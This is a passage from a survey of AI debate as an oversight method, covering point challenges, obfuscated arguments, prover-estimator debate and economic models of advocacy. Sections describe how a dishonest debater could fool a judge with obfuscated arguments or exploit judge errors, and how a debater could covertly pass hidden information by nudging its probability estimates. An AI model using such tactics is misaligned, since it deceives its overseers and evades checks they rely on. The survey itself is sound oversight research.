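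Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and human raters look only at that study. If the share of raters who find one is close enough to 75%, Alice wins.

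The number of human judgements now grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the raters' opinions. If K is 2 and no opinion shifts by more than 1 percentage point, the chance of a final yes shifts by less than 2 points. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the computation. For a million steps, that means well below 1,000.

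The fixed number is enormous even for small K. The protocol has the judge collect 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 human answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million for K = 1. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. The proof establishes that the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but these constants would have to be much smaller for anyone to use the method.

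### Twenty-three bits out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a transcript the judge has to read when chance plays no part. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. They prove that the judge never needs to read more than

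log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes over a million bits. Bob names one gate, which takes 20 bits because there are 2²⁰ to choose from. The judge reads those 20 bits and the 3 bits Alice wrote for that gate and its two inputs, then checks whether the gate's value follows from its inputs.

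A small circuit shows why this is enough. Take (a AND b) OR (c AND d), with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1. Both AND gates give 0, so the OR gate gives 0. If Alice wants the answer to be 1, she has to write 1 for the OR gate. If she leaves both AND gates at 0, the OR gate doesn't match its inputs. If she changes one of the AND gates to 1, the OR gate matches its inputs but that AND gate doesn't. She can move the mistake but can't get rid of it, even in a circuit with a million gates.

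Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, so a circuit of about a billion gates needs 33. There isn't much room for improvement. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing them at random would save 3 at most. (The debates that Feigenbaum described, in which the judge checks a fixed number of bits, get round this limit because they don't count reading the question.)

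The same paper includes a method with more turns. The debaters walk back through the circuit from the output to an input, taking turns to choose which way to go, and the judge reads one bit per layer, plus one more. A circuit of 1,048,576 gates has at least 21 layers. With 21 layers, the walk takes 21 turns and the judge reads 22 bits, one fewer than with the point challenge. With 1,000 layers, the walk takes 1,000 turns and the judge reads 1,001 bits, while the point challenge still takes one reply and 23 bits.

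A long argument doesn't necessarily need many replies. Halving takes 20 exchanges to find one bad step in a million because Alice reveals only one midpoint at a time. Once she has committed to all the steps, Bob can go straight to the bad one. This works only if she can write out every step, which rules out the exponentially long computations that halving was designed for.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the point challenge to every question that an open debate can settle. The two sides first hold the usual long debate. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have done on the transcript, and Bob names one wrong step in it. This single reply means the judge barely has to read the debate, but the debaters still have to hold it in full, because each needs the chance to respond to the other's moves.

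The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic. For an input of n = 2²⁰ bits, the formula gives 43 bits if judging the debate takes a circuit of n² gates and 63 if it takes n³ gates, though even 63 bits is very little to read.

### Spot checks instead of an opponent

If the judge checks only one step, it might seem simpler to drop Bob and check a few steps at random. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for such methods because they doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate requires two models of equal ability, both with the right incentives and at least one telling the truth.

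Chen and colleagues' main case is a computation whose answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements in it are wrong. Suppose the answer holds with errors in up to 1% of them. A lone advocate who wants to change it then has to falsify more than 1%, and a judge who checks 300 at random will catch at least one false judgement about 95% of the time. The full methods are more complicated, because the judge also has to know that the advocate asked the right questions. They argue that human judgement is so error-prone that an answer which depends on every judgement being right wouldn't mean much anyway.

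Random checks are much less useful when the answer depends on a single detail, such as one comma in a contract. If one judgement in a million is false, 300 random checks will find it only 0.03% of the time. Bob can point it out in his reply every time, provided he knows where it is. An opponent who can point to the error therefore helps most when a single mistake ruins the whole argument, and much less when the argument can tolerate a few.

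### What each rule assumes, and how a liar could use it

| | Questioning a saved copy | Point challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | What an earlier claim meant | Every step of the argument |
| Copies of the opponent | Essential | Needed only if steps involve chance |
| Memory | The copy must not know the later debate | A written record is enough |
| What the honest debater must know | How the copy will answer | Which step is wrong |
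| What the judge must be able to do | Recognise a contradiction or an evasion | Check one step in isolation |

The copies are easy to make with a language model, by running the same model without the later messages. Courts can't do this with a witness, who remembers the earlier questions and can guess where the new ones are leading.

Each rule also makes up for a weakness in the other. A point challenge assumes that a step means the same thing in isolation as it did in the full argument. That is true of a gate in a circuit, but often not of a sentence about an iceberg. An honest debater could question a copy to settle what the sentence meant before challenging it.

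But the dishonest debater can use the same rules. A debater may ask a question ten times and show the judge only one answer, so a liar can question copies of the honest debater until one says something clumsy. If each copy has a 10% chance of doing so, ten attempts will produce at least one clumsy answer about 65% of the time.

The point challenge lets a dishonest Bob search a sound transcript for a step that the judge will get wrong. If the judge reliably misjudges one step in 100,000, a transcript of a million steps contains about ten such steps, and Bob needs to find only one. The theorems for computations without chance exclude this by assuming that the judge checks every step correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether their results still hold if the judge is wrong about some steps.

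## When the honest side cannot find the flaw

A point challenge works only if Bob knows which step to name, and often he won't. People can be sure from experience that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error in a long argument for it. Extra turns do little to help a debater in that position, who can only repeat that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

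Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both sides know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. A few bad steps are enough to ruin the argument, and it is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she isn't hiding it from Bob.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that such a number has factors, without finding them. Alice claims it has none, because there are none below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without learning something about the factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that there is no known polynomial-time method for finding them. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge,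 because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test, so his failure to find a factor proves very little.

### Arguments from the physics debates

Cases from the physics debates worried the researchers more. They could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one argument, the false answer "It speeds up" followed from answering yes to two subquestions, which rested on a tree of further subquestions. At the early branches nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every entry.

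One reader noticed that in the debate about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so a better physicist might have found them.

The recipe for such arguments is short. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as not, and makes two statements:

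1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two statements is false. If A is true, the second must be false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second holds, because it covers only the case where A is true. Bob knows this, but unless he knows whether A is true, he can only guess which statement to attack. Alice can then defend either statement in the same way with a new claim. That gives four statements, one of them false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. She only has to write two per round, because the debate follows a single branch.

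### Ten halvings, 1,024 steps

To reach the false step, Bob has to pick the right half ten times in a row. If he is guessing, his chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An eleventh round can't help, because after ten halvings only one step is left, and it is almost certainly sound. Even if Bob could start again from the top and never followed the same branch twice, he would need 512 debates for an even chance, and by then the judge would have checked half the argument.

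Some knowledge of where the mistake lies helps Bob far more than extra rounds do:

| How often Bob picks the right half | Chance of reaching the false step in ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The judge learns almost nothing from a debate in which Bob guesses. In a sound argument the last step always passes the check, and in the obfuscated one it passes 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge who began 50% confident that the argument was sound should be 50.02% confident after seeing the step pass.

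The judge still has to decide who wins, and both simple rules are bad. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find a faulty step, she can win with false arguments. If she loses whenever Bob insists there is one, she will also lose with long arguments that are sound. The honest physics arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two with about 30 entries each, with less than half of each tree expanded. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

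This removes much of the benefit that complexity theory seemed to offer, because the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class close to NP except that the judge may toss coins while checking the proof. A single speech with no reply achieves roughly the same.

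Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in the point challenge by having Alice write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, while a version that people can check might be as long as all the text the model was trained on. The post suggests that Bob could instead test Alice on a related problem whose answer he has planted. In the factoring example, he might multiply two primes of his own and ask her to find them. If she can't, she isn't justified in claiming to know where factors lie. This test works for only some kinds of problem.

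### Estimates instead of objections

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses which part to debate next, a choice that earlier designs gave to her opponent.

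The payments are what make this work. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses:

1. At the start, Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small sum if a random draw with that probability agrees with her answer.
2. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's last estimate for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim, and Bob puts probabilities on the parts.
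3. A random draw from those probabilities makes each part true or false, which settles whether the claim itself would be true. If Alice said "too low" and the claim comes out true, she earns the gap between 100% and Bob's earlier estimate. If it comes out false, she pays the whole estimate. "Too high" works the other way round.
4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the draw.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human check at the end counts most.

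Suppose Alice defends a false claim with the 1,024-step argument. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, so she earns nothing at the start. Since he doesn't know which half is bad, he gives each half a 50% chance of being sound. Alice picks one, and Bob gives each of its two quarters 75%. After ten splits he gives the last step 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%. If Alice bets that this is too low, she will almost always be right, but she wins 1/1,024 of the stake each time. The one time in 1,024 that the step is false, she loses 1,023/1,024 of it. On average she gains nothing in this round or any earlier one, because Bob's probabilities are consistent with one another. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob would have collected the first payment.

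Bob couldn't find the flaw in the argument, but he beat it by accurately stating how little he knew. His reply contains no new facts about the subject.

### What the stability assumption demands

An honest Alice now has a harder time. Suppose all 1,024 steps are sound and she presents them at once. A dishonest Bob can declare her conclusion false while doubting each step by only 1/1,024. His error on each step is so small that Alice can win hardly anything from him, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

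To rule this out, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. If each part's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the main claim wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the claim is to errors in its parts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with 90 studies of a drug, 60 of them favourable, and the claim that a majority are favourable. To overturn this claim, Bob has to discredit 15 of the 60. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to doubt each favourable study by 25%, and Alice can gain from an error that large. Here ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 90 studies to be right, ρ would be 90.

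Errors can multiply at each level, so an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest stake, where d is the number of splits. For ten halvings in which both halves must be true, ρ is 2 and the payoff is 1/2,048 of the largest stake. Training would have to detect that small reward amid the noise of thousands of debates. This is about as bad as choosing branches at random, so the new protocol has no real advantage for a strict chain of reasoning.

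Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that stability is needed for usefulness and not for safety. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still deny a lying Alice any profit, but she may also fail to win with the truth. Barnes replied in the comments that she had always seen obfuscation as this second kind of problem, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples, and pointed out that it excludes proofs that need every step to be right. (She was discussing a stricter definition, under which errors could not grow at all. The current one lets them grow by a factor of ρ, at the price just described.)

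An advocate can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, but this works only if their errors are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Ninety studies that all rely on one faulty blood test may all be wrong at once. If Alice uses voting in her argument, safety also depends on that independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence were independent.

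The proof makes other demands that might not hold in practice:

- Alice must know the right answer to every part she puts forward, so she can't lean on a claim she merely suspects.
- Bob must have about the same knowledge and abilities as Alice. Irving accepts that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.
- The human judgments at the bottom have to be sound. One commenter imagined judges who always distrust gloomy-sounding claims. Alice could word the parts so that Bob had to contradict either the judges or himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue.

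Even if all this holds, the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Nobody can run the algorithm it uses to construct one, because each step requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts per split. This factor is 64 for two parts, about a billion for ten, and far too large to be useful for the 90 studies in the drug example. Six studies, four of them favourable, would give the same ρ of 4 but a factor of about 260,000. The bound is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a handful of parts.

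### Picking a part by chance

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and win at once, or pick a part at random for the next round. He weights the random choice by how much each part matters, which he can calculate from the structure of the argument. After the last split, a human judge checks the one remaining claim.

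If Alice's claim is false, Bob lands on a false part with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ:

| What each claim rests on | ρ | Rounds | Claims at the bottom of the tree | Bob's guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parts, both needed | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 said to be favourable | about 4 | 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 |
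| The same | about 4 | 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 said to be favourable | 50 | 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 2,500 |

If each debate has a 1 in 16 chance of catching a lie, running the debate 47 times would catch it about 95% of the time. That would take far less work than having people check 9,801 claims.

In this theory, an extra round lowers Bob's guaranteed chance by a factor of ρ. It is worth having only because it narrows the dispute to something the judge can check.

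The new protocol is better than prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does, whereas the estimator's best strategy depends on hers. Bob also doesn't need to judge which parts of the argument are false, so a program that could read the argument's structure could presumably do his job. That makes the protocol closer to a well-designed spot check than to a rebuttal. The error-tolerant computations that Chen and colleagues check without any opponent are a special case of low ρ.

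Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. To be right 95% of the time about the 1,024-step argument, Bob and the judge together would need at least 922 human judgments, even if Bob is honest and can see the entire tree. To do better, Bob would need another way to find the mistake, such as knowing the subject well enough to recognise which branch looks wrong. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make use of that.

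### True answers with a hidden purpose

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a different gap in the guarantees. Its debater gives the correct answer, is as accurate as the rules require and wins, but uses its freedom in choosing what to report to pass on other information.

They study the version of the point challenge in which Alice states a probability for each step. The judge tolerates small errors, up to 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) when the sensitivity constant K is 1. So Alice can move her estimates slightly up or down depending on some hidden fact, without much risk of losing. Each adjustment reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to reveal.

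As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner check for estimates that lean the same way over many rounds. The check limits this kind of signalling but makes more work for the judge. Their result means that a long debate can have a side effect that judge accuracy doesn't measure, but it doesn't imply that honest debaters lose more often.

### Training small models on the protocol

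Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger models in place of the human judge. They updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to a nearly fixed opponent, as the theory requires.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator's guesses stayed near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

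Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish that. They list small models and limited computing power among their limitations, and training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. They also kept the debates shallow and never tested an obfuscated argument. The experiment does show that the assumptions can fail before anyone tries to cheat. If the prover can't split a claim into relevant parts, the estimator has no stable argument to assess.

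### Whether an honest reply is affordable

Under the current theory, an honest reply is easy when each claim rests on plenty of independent evidence and a few splits reduce the dispute to something a person can judge. It is hard when every step has to be right, unless the honest debater has some insight into where the mistake lies. Nobody has measured how sensitive real arguments are. Bob's guaranteed chance per debate is 1 in 64 if ρ is typically 4 and three splits are enough, but 1 in 100,000 if ρ is 10 and five are needed.

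There are reasons to hope for the lower figure. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using software to check the mathematical parts of an argument, where a single error can invalidate the whole, and debate for the parts that rest on accumulated evidence. But a legal contract or a large computer program may be hard to divide this way. In 2025, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for relying on debate to train very capable systems.

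In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, the researcher Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which debaters who can see a textbook proof argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. The dishonest side could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest side would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes's physics debates ran into obfuscation, but Irving thinks that follow-on experiments with debate and similar methods have been too weak in various ways to detect it. Obfuscation may rarely arise in debates about a short story, because the honest debater can often settle a dispute by quoting a sentence.

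## Economic models: when a counter-argument changes the verdict

Economists have long studied disputes that one document could settle if somebody produced it. In most of their models, advocates can't forge evidence but can withhold it, like debaters who may quote only genuine sentences from a story. The judge then has to infer what an advocate has left out. An opponent can help, but a suspicious judge may not need one.

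### What silence tells a suspicious judge

Suppose every restaurant owner has an inspector's certificate with a grade from 1 to 5 and can show it or hide it. A guest who sees no certificate might assume an average grade of 3. But then owners with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs, so a hidden grade must be 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Owners with a 3 now do better by showing theirs. By the same reasoning, owners with a 2 show theirs too, and only the 1s stay hidden. A guest who treats every hidden certificate as a 1 therefore learns every grade without anyone arguing against the owners.

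*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) uses models of this kind to examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically, knows what the parties want and is well informed about the matter in dispute, in which case a consultancy would work as well as a debate.

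The guest's reasoning weakens if some owners have no certificate. Likewise, a judge learns less from an advocate's silence when the judge is less sure the advocate has the evidence. Suppose a document is equally likely to help or hurt an advocate, who finds it 80% of the time and shows it only if it helps. When the advocate shows nothing, there is still a 1 in 6 chance that the document would have helped. If the advocate finds it only half the time, that chance is 1 in 3.

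Milgrom and Roberts also considered a naive judge. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that such a judge learns only what somebody shows. If two of five reports favour Alice, three favour Bob, and only Alice can speak, she will show her two and the judge will side with her. If Bob can speak too, the judge will see all five. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that the judge learns everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it.

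Competition doesn't always meet that condition. Two rival cigarette makers might expose each other's false advertising while both keep quiet about cancer. A judged debate avoids most of this problem because one side's win is the other's loss. But if both answers are wrong, neither debater has a reason to say so.

This argument supports hearing both sides, but it doesn't show that they should answer each other. If Alice and Bob handed over their reports in sealed envelopes at the same moment, the judge would still see the same five.

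### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

A reply matters more when advocates can make false claims and can prove only a little. Lipman and Seppi showed in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) that a judge can still learn everything even then. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they looked for rules that work even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers want different outcomes, the speakers need surprisingly little proof.

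One such rule is to believe a particular speaker unless the other refutes the claim. In an invented example, Alice has lost between $1,000 and $10,000, in whole thousands. She wants as much compensation as possible, and Bob wants to pay as little as possible. For each wrong figure, Bob has a document that disproves it, but he may show only one. The judge awards whatever Alice asks for, or nothing if Bob disproves her figure.

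If the true loss is 4, Alice should ask for 4, since Bob can disprove any higher figure. His document would be weak evidence by itself, because it rules out only one figure in ten, but it is enough because he picks it after hearing her figure. If he had to pick it beforehand, Alice could ask for a random figure from 5 to 10, and he would catch her only one time in six. The order of speaking therefore matters here, even though Alice tells the truth and Bob never shows a document when he replies second.

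Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, found a similar effect in assemblies that debate before voting. Speakers reveal everything before the first vote if the rules let them restart the debate before each vote.

Lipman and Seppi's rule depends on Bob being able to refute a false claim. If Alice supports a lie with an obfuscated argument, Bob can't refute it, and the judge, who believes her by default, will accept the lie.

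### Five weekdays and time for two reports

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) calculated exactly how many wrong verdicts a reply prevents in a small model. The model fits an example from their survey, in which two television channels compete on five weekdays and an expert has reported which is better on each day. The better channel overall is the one that wins at least three days. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports, but the listener has read none.

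Each day can favour either channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible weeks, and a mistake in any of them counts equally. Alice can cite only days that favour A, and Bob only days that favour B. The listener has time to hear only two reports. With time for three, the listener wouldn't need Bob, because Alice would either cite three days that favour A or lose.

| What the listener allows | Wrong verdicts in 32 weeks |
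|---|---|
| Nobody speaks, A always wins | 16 |
| Alice cites any two days | 10 |
| Alice cites two days, best rule | 4 |
| Each cites one day at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| Alice cites a day, any reply from Bob defeats it | 15 |
| Alice cites a day, Bob must reply from the same group of days | 7 |
| Alice cites a day, Bob replies, best rule | 3 |
| Alice lists three days, Bob may refute one | 0 |

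If any two days are enough, Alice wrongly wins the ten weeks in which she has exactly two. The listener does better by accepting only any two of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday together. Any three days include such a pair, so Alice never loses a week she should win. She wrongly wins only the four weeks in which she has an accepted pair and no other days.

Giving Bob one of the two slots slightly increases the number of mistakes if he has to speak without hearing Alice. The best rule for simultaneous speeches is that Bob wins if he cites a day next to Alice's, counting Friday as next to Monday. In ten of the 32 weeks, each side has to guess what the other will cite, and the verdict is wrong half the time, which gives five mistakes on average.

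If Bob hears Alice first, the minimum falls to three. One rule that achieves this is:

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he cites |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The rule lets the listener learn about days that nobody cites, even though it looks arbitrary. If Alice cites Tuesday and Bob can't cite Wednesday or Friday, then all three days favour her, which is a majority, so she should win. If she cites Monday and Bob can't cite Tuesday, then at least those two days favour her, which makes a majority likely but not certain.

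Alice has only five possible openings, and there are ten ways to have exactly three good days. If she wins by opening with Tuesday, Thursday or Friday, she has proved three good days, but each of these openings covers only one of the ten combinations. The Monday and Wednesday openings cover three each, but each also lets her win in one case where she has only two good days. This leads to three mistakes. Alice wrongly wins when only Monday and Tuesday are good, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and wrongly loses when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday are good.

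If every reply counted, Bob would win unless all five days favoured Alice. That would produce 15 mistakes, barely better than hearing nobody. If no reply counted, Alice would win if even one day favoured her, which would also produce 15 mistakes. A reply is informative only if the honest side can usually make it and the dishonest side usually can't.

The listener has no reason to depart from the rule after hearing the debate. Suppose Alice cites Monday and both sides follow the strategies Glazer and Rubinstein describe. If Bob replies with Tuesday, the chance that A is the better channel is 20%. If he replies with Wednesday, it is 75%, because he would have cited Tuesday if he could. If he replies with Thursday or Friday, it is 100%. These replies each prove that one day favours Bob, but the listener should draw very different conclusions from them.

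Under this rule, which of two days wins can even depend on which is cited first. Alice wins if she cites Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday, but she also wins if she cites Wednesday and he replies with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has some pair like this. Weighing equal arguments unequally may therefore be a good way to use limited time, even though it looks like a mistake.

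People seem to have similar intuitions. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University how to answer an opponent who had cited Tuesday, and about 69% preferred Wednesday to Thursday. In another question, the opponent cited falling education levels in Bangkok, and students could answer with rising levels in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students asked chose Manila. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

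But the rules people find natural aren't the best ones. In the cities example, a natural rule is that Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. Under this rule, the listener makes seven mistakes. If the listener instead let Alice name two cities from the same group and ignored Bob, he would make four. A right of reply can therefore do worse than a longer speech by one side if the listener has a poor rule for judging replies.

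Even with the best rule, replacing Alice's second argument with Bob's reply prevents only one wrong verdict in every 32 cases, or about 3 percentage points. Letting Bob hear Alice before he speaks, instead of having them speak simultaneously, prevents two in 32, or about 6 points. This comparison is close to the clean experiment described at the start, because the listener hears the same amount of evidence either way. Glazer and Rubinstein didn't intend a general theory of debate, and a different number of issues would give different figures.

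The last row of the first table drops one of their restrictions by letting Alice make claims she can't prove. She lists three days, and Bob wins if he shows that one of them favours B, which makes this a small version of a point challenge. If she has three good days, she can list them and Bob can't win. If she has fewer, any list of three must include one that favours B. The listener never errs and hears at most one report. Without Bob's reply the list would be worthless, because Alice could write down any three days.

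### Paying people to look for evidence

All these advocates already know the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to pay people to find the facts when an employer can base their pay only on the final decision. Beniers and colleagues explain that this makes it hard to motivate one person to look for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a researcher advises a government on whether to raise, cut or keep a budget, and earns a fee only if the budget changes. Once the researcher finds a good reason to raise it, they have a financial incentive to stop looking, because a good reason to cut it would cancel the first and lose them the fee. Paying for an unchanged budget doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher could then earn the fee by finding nothing.

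Using two advocates solves this problem, with one looking for reasons to raise the budget and the other for reasons to cut it. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time, and an advocate earns a fee only by finding evidence when the other side finds none. That happens a quarter of the time, so a fee of $4,000 is just enough to make the search worthwhile. The government gets evidence on both sides before either advocate has heard the other, so this benefit comes from the opening arguments, not the reply.

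Beniers and colleagues then let the search take longer. If one side finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and will give up unless it is also paid when the budget stays unchanged. If there is enough time, the government can get the same evidence for less money by having the advocates search in turn, since it can then set the second advocate's fee according to what the first has found. When time is short, searching in turn leaves each side less time to search, and the government gets less evidence. This arrangement is less necessary in a debate with only two possible verdicts, because the second side can still win after the first has found something.

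### A question without a right to answer it

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models both the search for evidence and the reply. A plaintiff has to produce evidence to win. There is always one piece of evidence, which in the paper's numerical example points the right way 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second piece, which settles the case. A plaintiff who finds both may show the first and hide the second. The defendant shows the second piece if they have found it. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer can only question the plaintiff, hoping to convince the judge that something is missing.

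This questioning is imperfect, and honest plaintiffs sometimes fail it. Fluet and Lanzi compare three procedures, the last of which lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions, known as redirect examination:

| | No questions | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plaintiff fails | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
| Deceitful plaintiff fails | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
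| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Correct verdicts | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. Cross-examination alone lowers accuracy by 3.1 points, although it exposes most deceitful plaintiffs. The defendant's lawyer wants plaintiffs to fail as often as possible, honest or not, and so makes the questions as harsh as the judge will tolerate. At that limit, a plaintiff who fails is equally likely to deserve to win or lose. Ruling against such plaintiffs therefore replaces some wrong verdicts for the plaintiff with wrong verdicts for the defendant, without making the judge right more often.

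The loss comes from both sides searching less for evidence. The defendant can rely partly on questioning instead, and for the plaintiff, good evidence may no longer win.

Redirect examination limits the harsh questions, because the plaintiff's lawyer can undo the effect of any that mostly catch honest people. The lawyers then produce the same information as a neutral judge who could ask the same questions. But the exchange can still lower accuracy. With a second set of possible questions, accuracy was 76.8% without any questioning, 71.7% with cross-examination alone, and 76.0% with redirect added. Adding a right to answer raised accuracy by about 4 points with both sets of questions, while the whole exchange changed it by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. These figures are calculated from assumed numbers.

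The effort of speaking can have similar effects. Emons and Fluet find that when reporting evidence takes effort, the parties typically don't reveal everything, and the judge may reach a better outcome by barring one of them from reporting. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* adds that an extra speaker can leave the judge worse off if proving things takes effort, because each speaker may reveal less when the other reveals more. A training penalty on long speeches would discourage speaking in the same way, so it could suppress useful evidence as well as padding.

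### Which assumptions hold for AI advocates

The rule against forged evidence applies to quotations that software has checked, but not to a debater's summaries, calculations or reasoning. Lipman and Seppi's rule allows for false claims of that kind, as long as the opponent can expose them. Models in which the listener can check a claim personally belong in the later discussion of fact-checking.

Designers know their debaters' motives better than a court knows a witness's, because they assign the sides and choose the reward. But untrained debaters don't always argue to win, as the concessions and missed rebuttals in Khan and colleagues' experiments showed. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, if Bob doesn't cite Tuesday, Tuesday must favour Alice, whereas a real debater in Bob's place may have overlooked it.

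In debates about a story, the judge knows that both debaters have read the whole text. This reduces Fluet and Lanzi's problem of hidden evidence, because a debater can quote a sentence the opponent left out instead of hinting that one exists. The problem returns when the debaters have to search a large archive or run expensive experiments. Full access also gives the judge more reason to be suspicious when a debater stays silent, but a judge who hasn't read the story may not know which sentence the debater should have quoted.

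The least realistic assumption is that the judge infers correctly. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, judge models found consultants about equally convincing whether they had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. These judges resemble Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge more than the suspicious one, so they have more to gain from hearing an opponent. They are also unlikely to work out on their own that a reply about Thursday is an admission about Wednesday.

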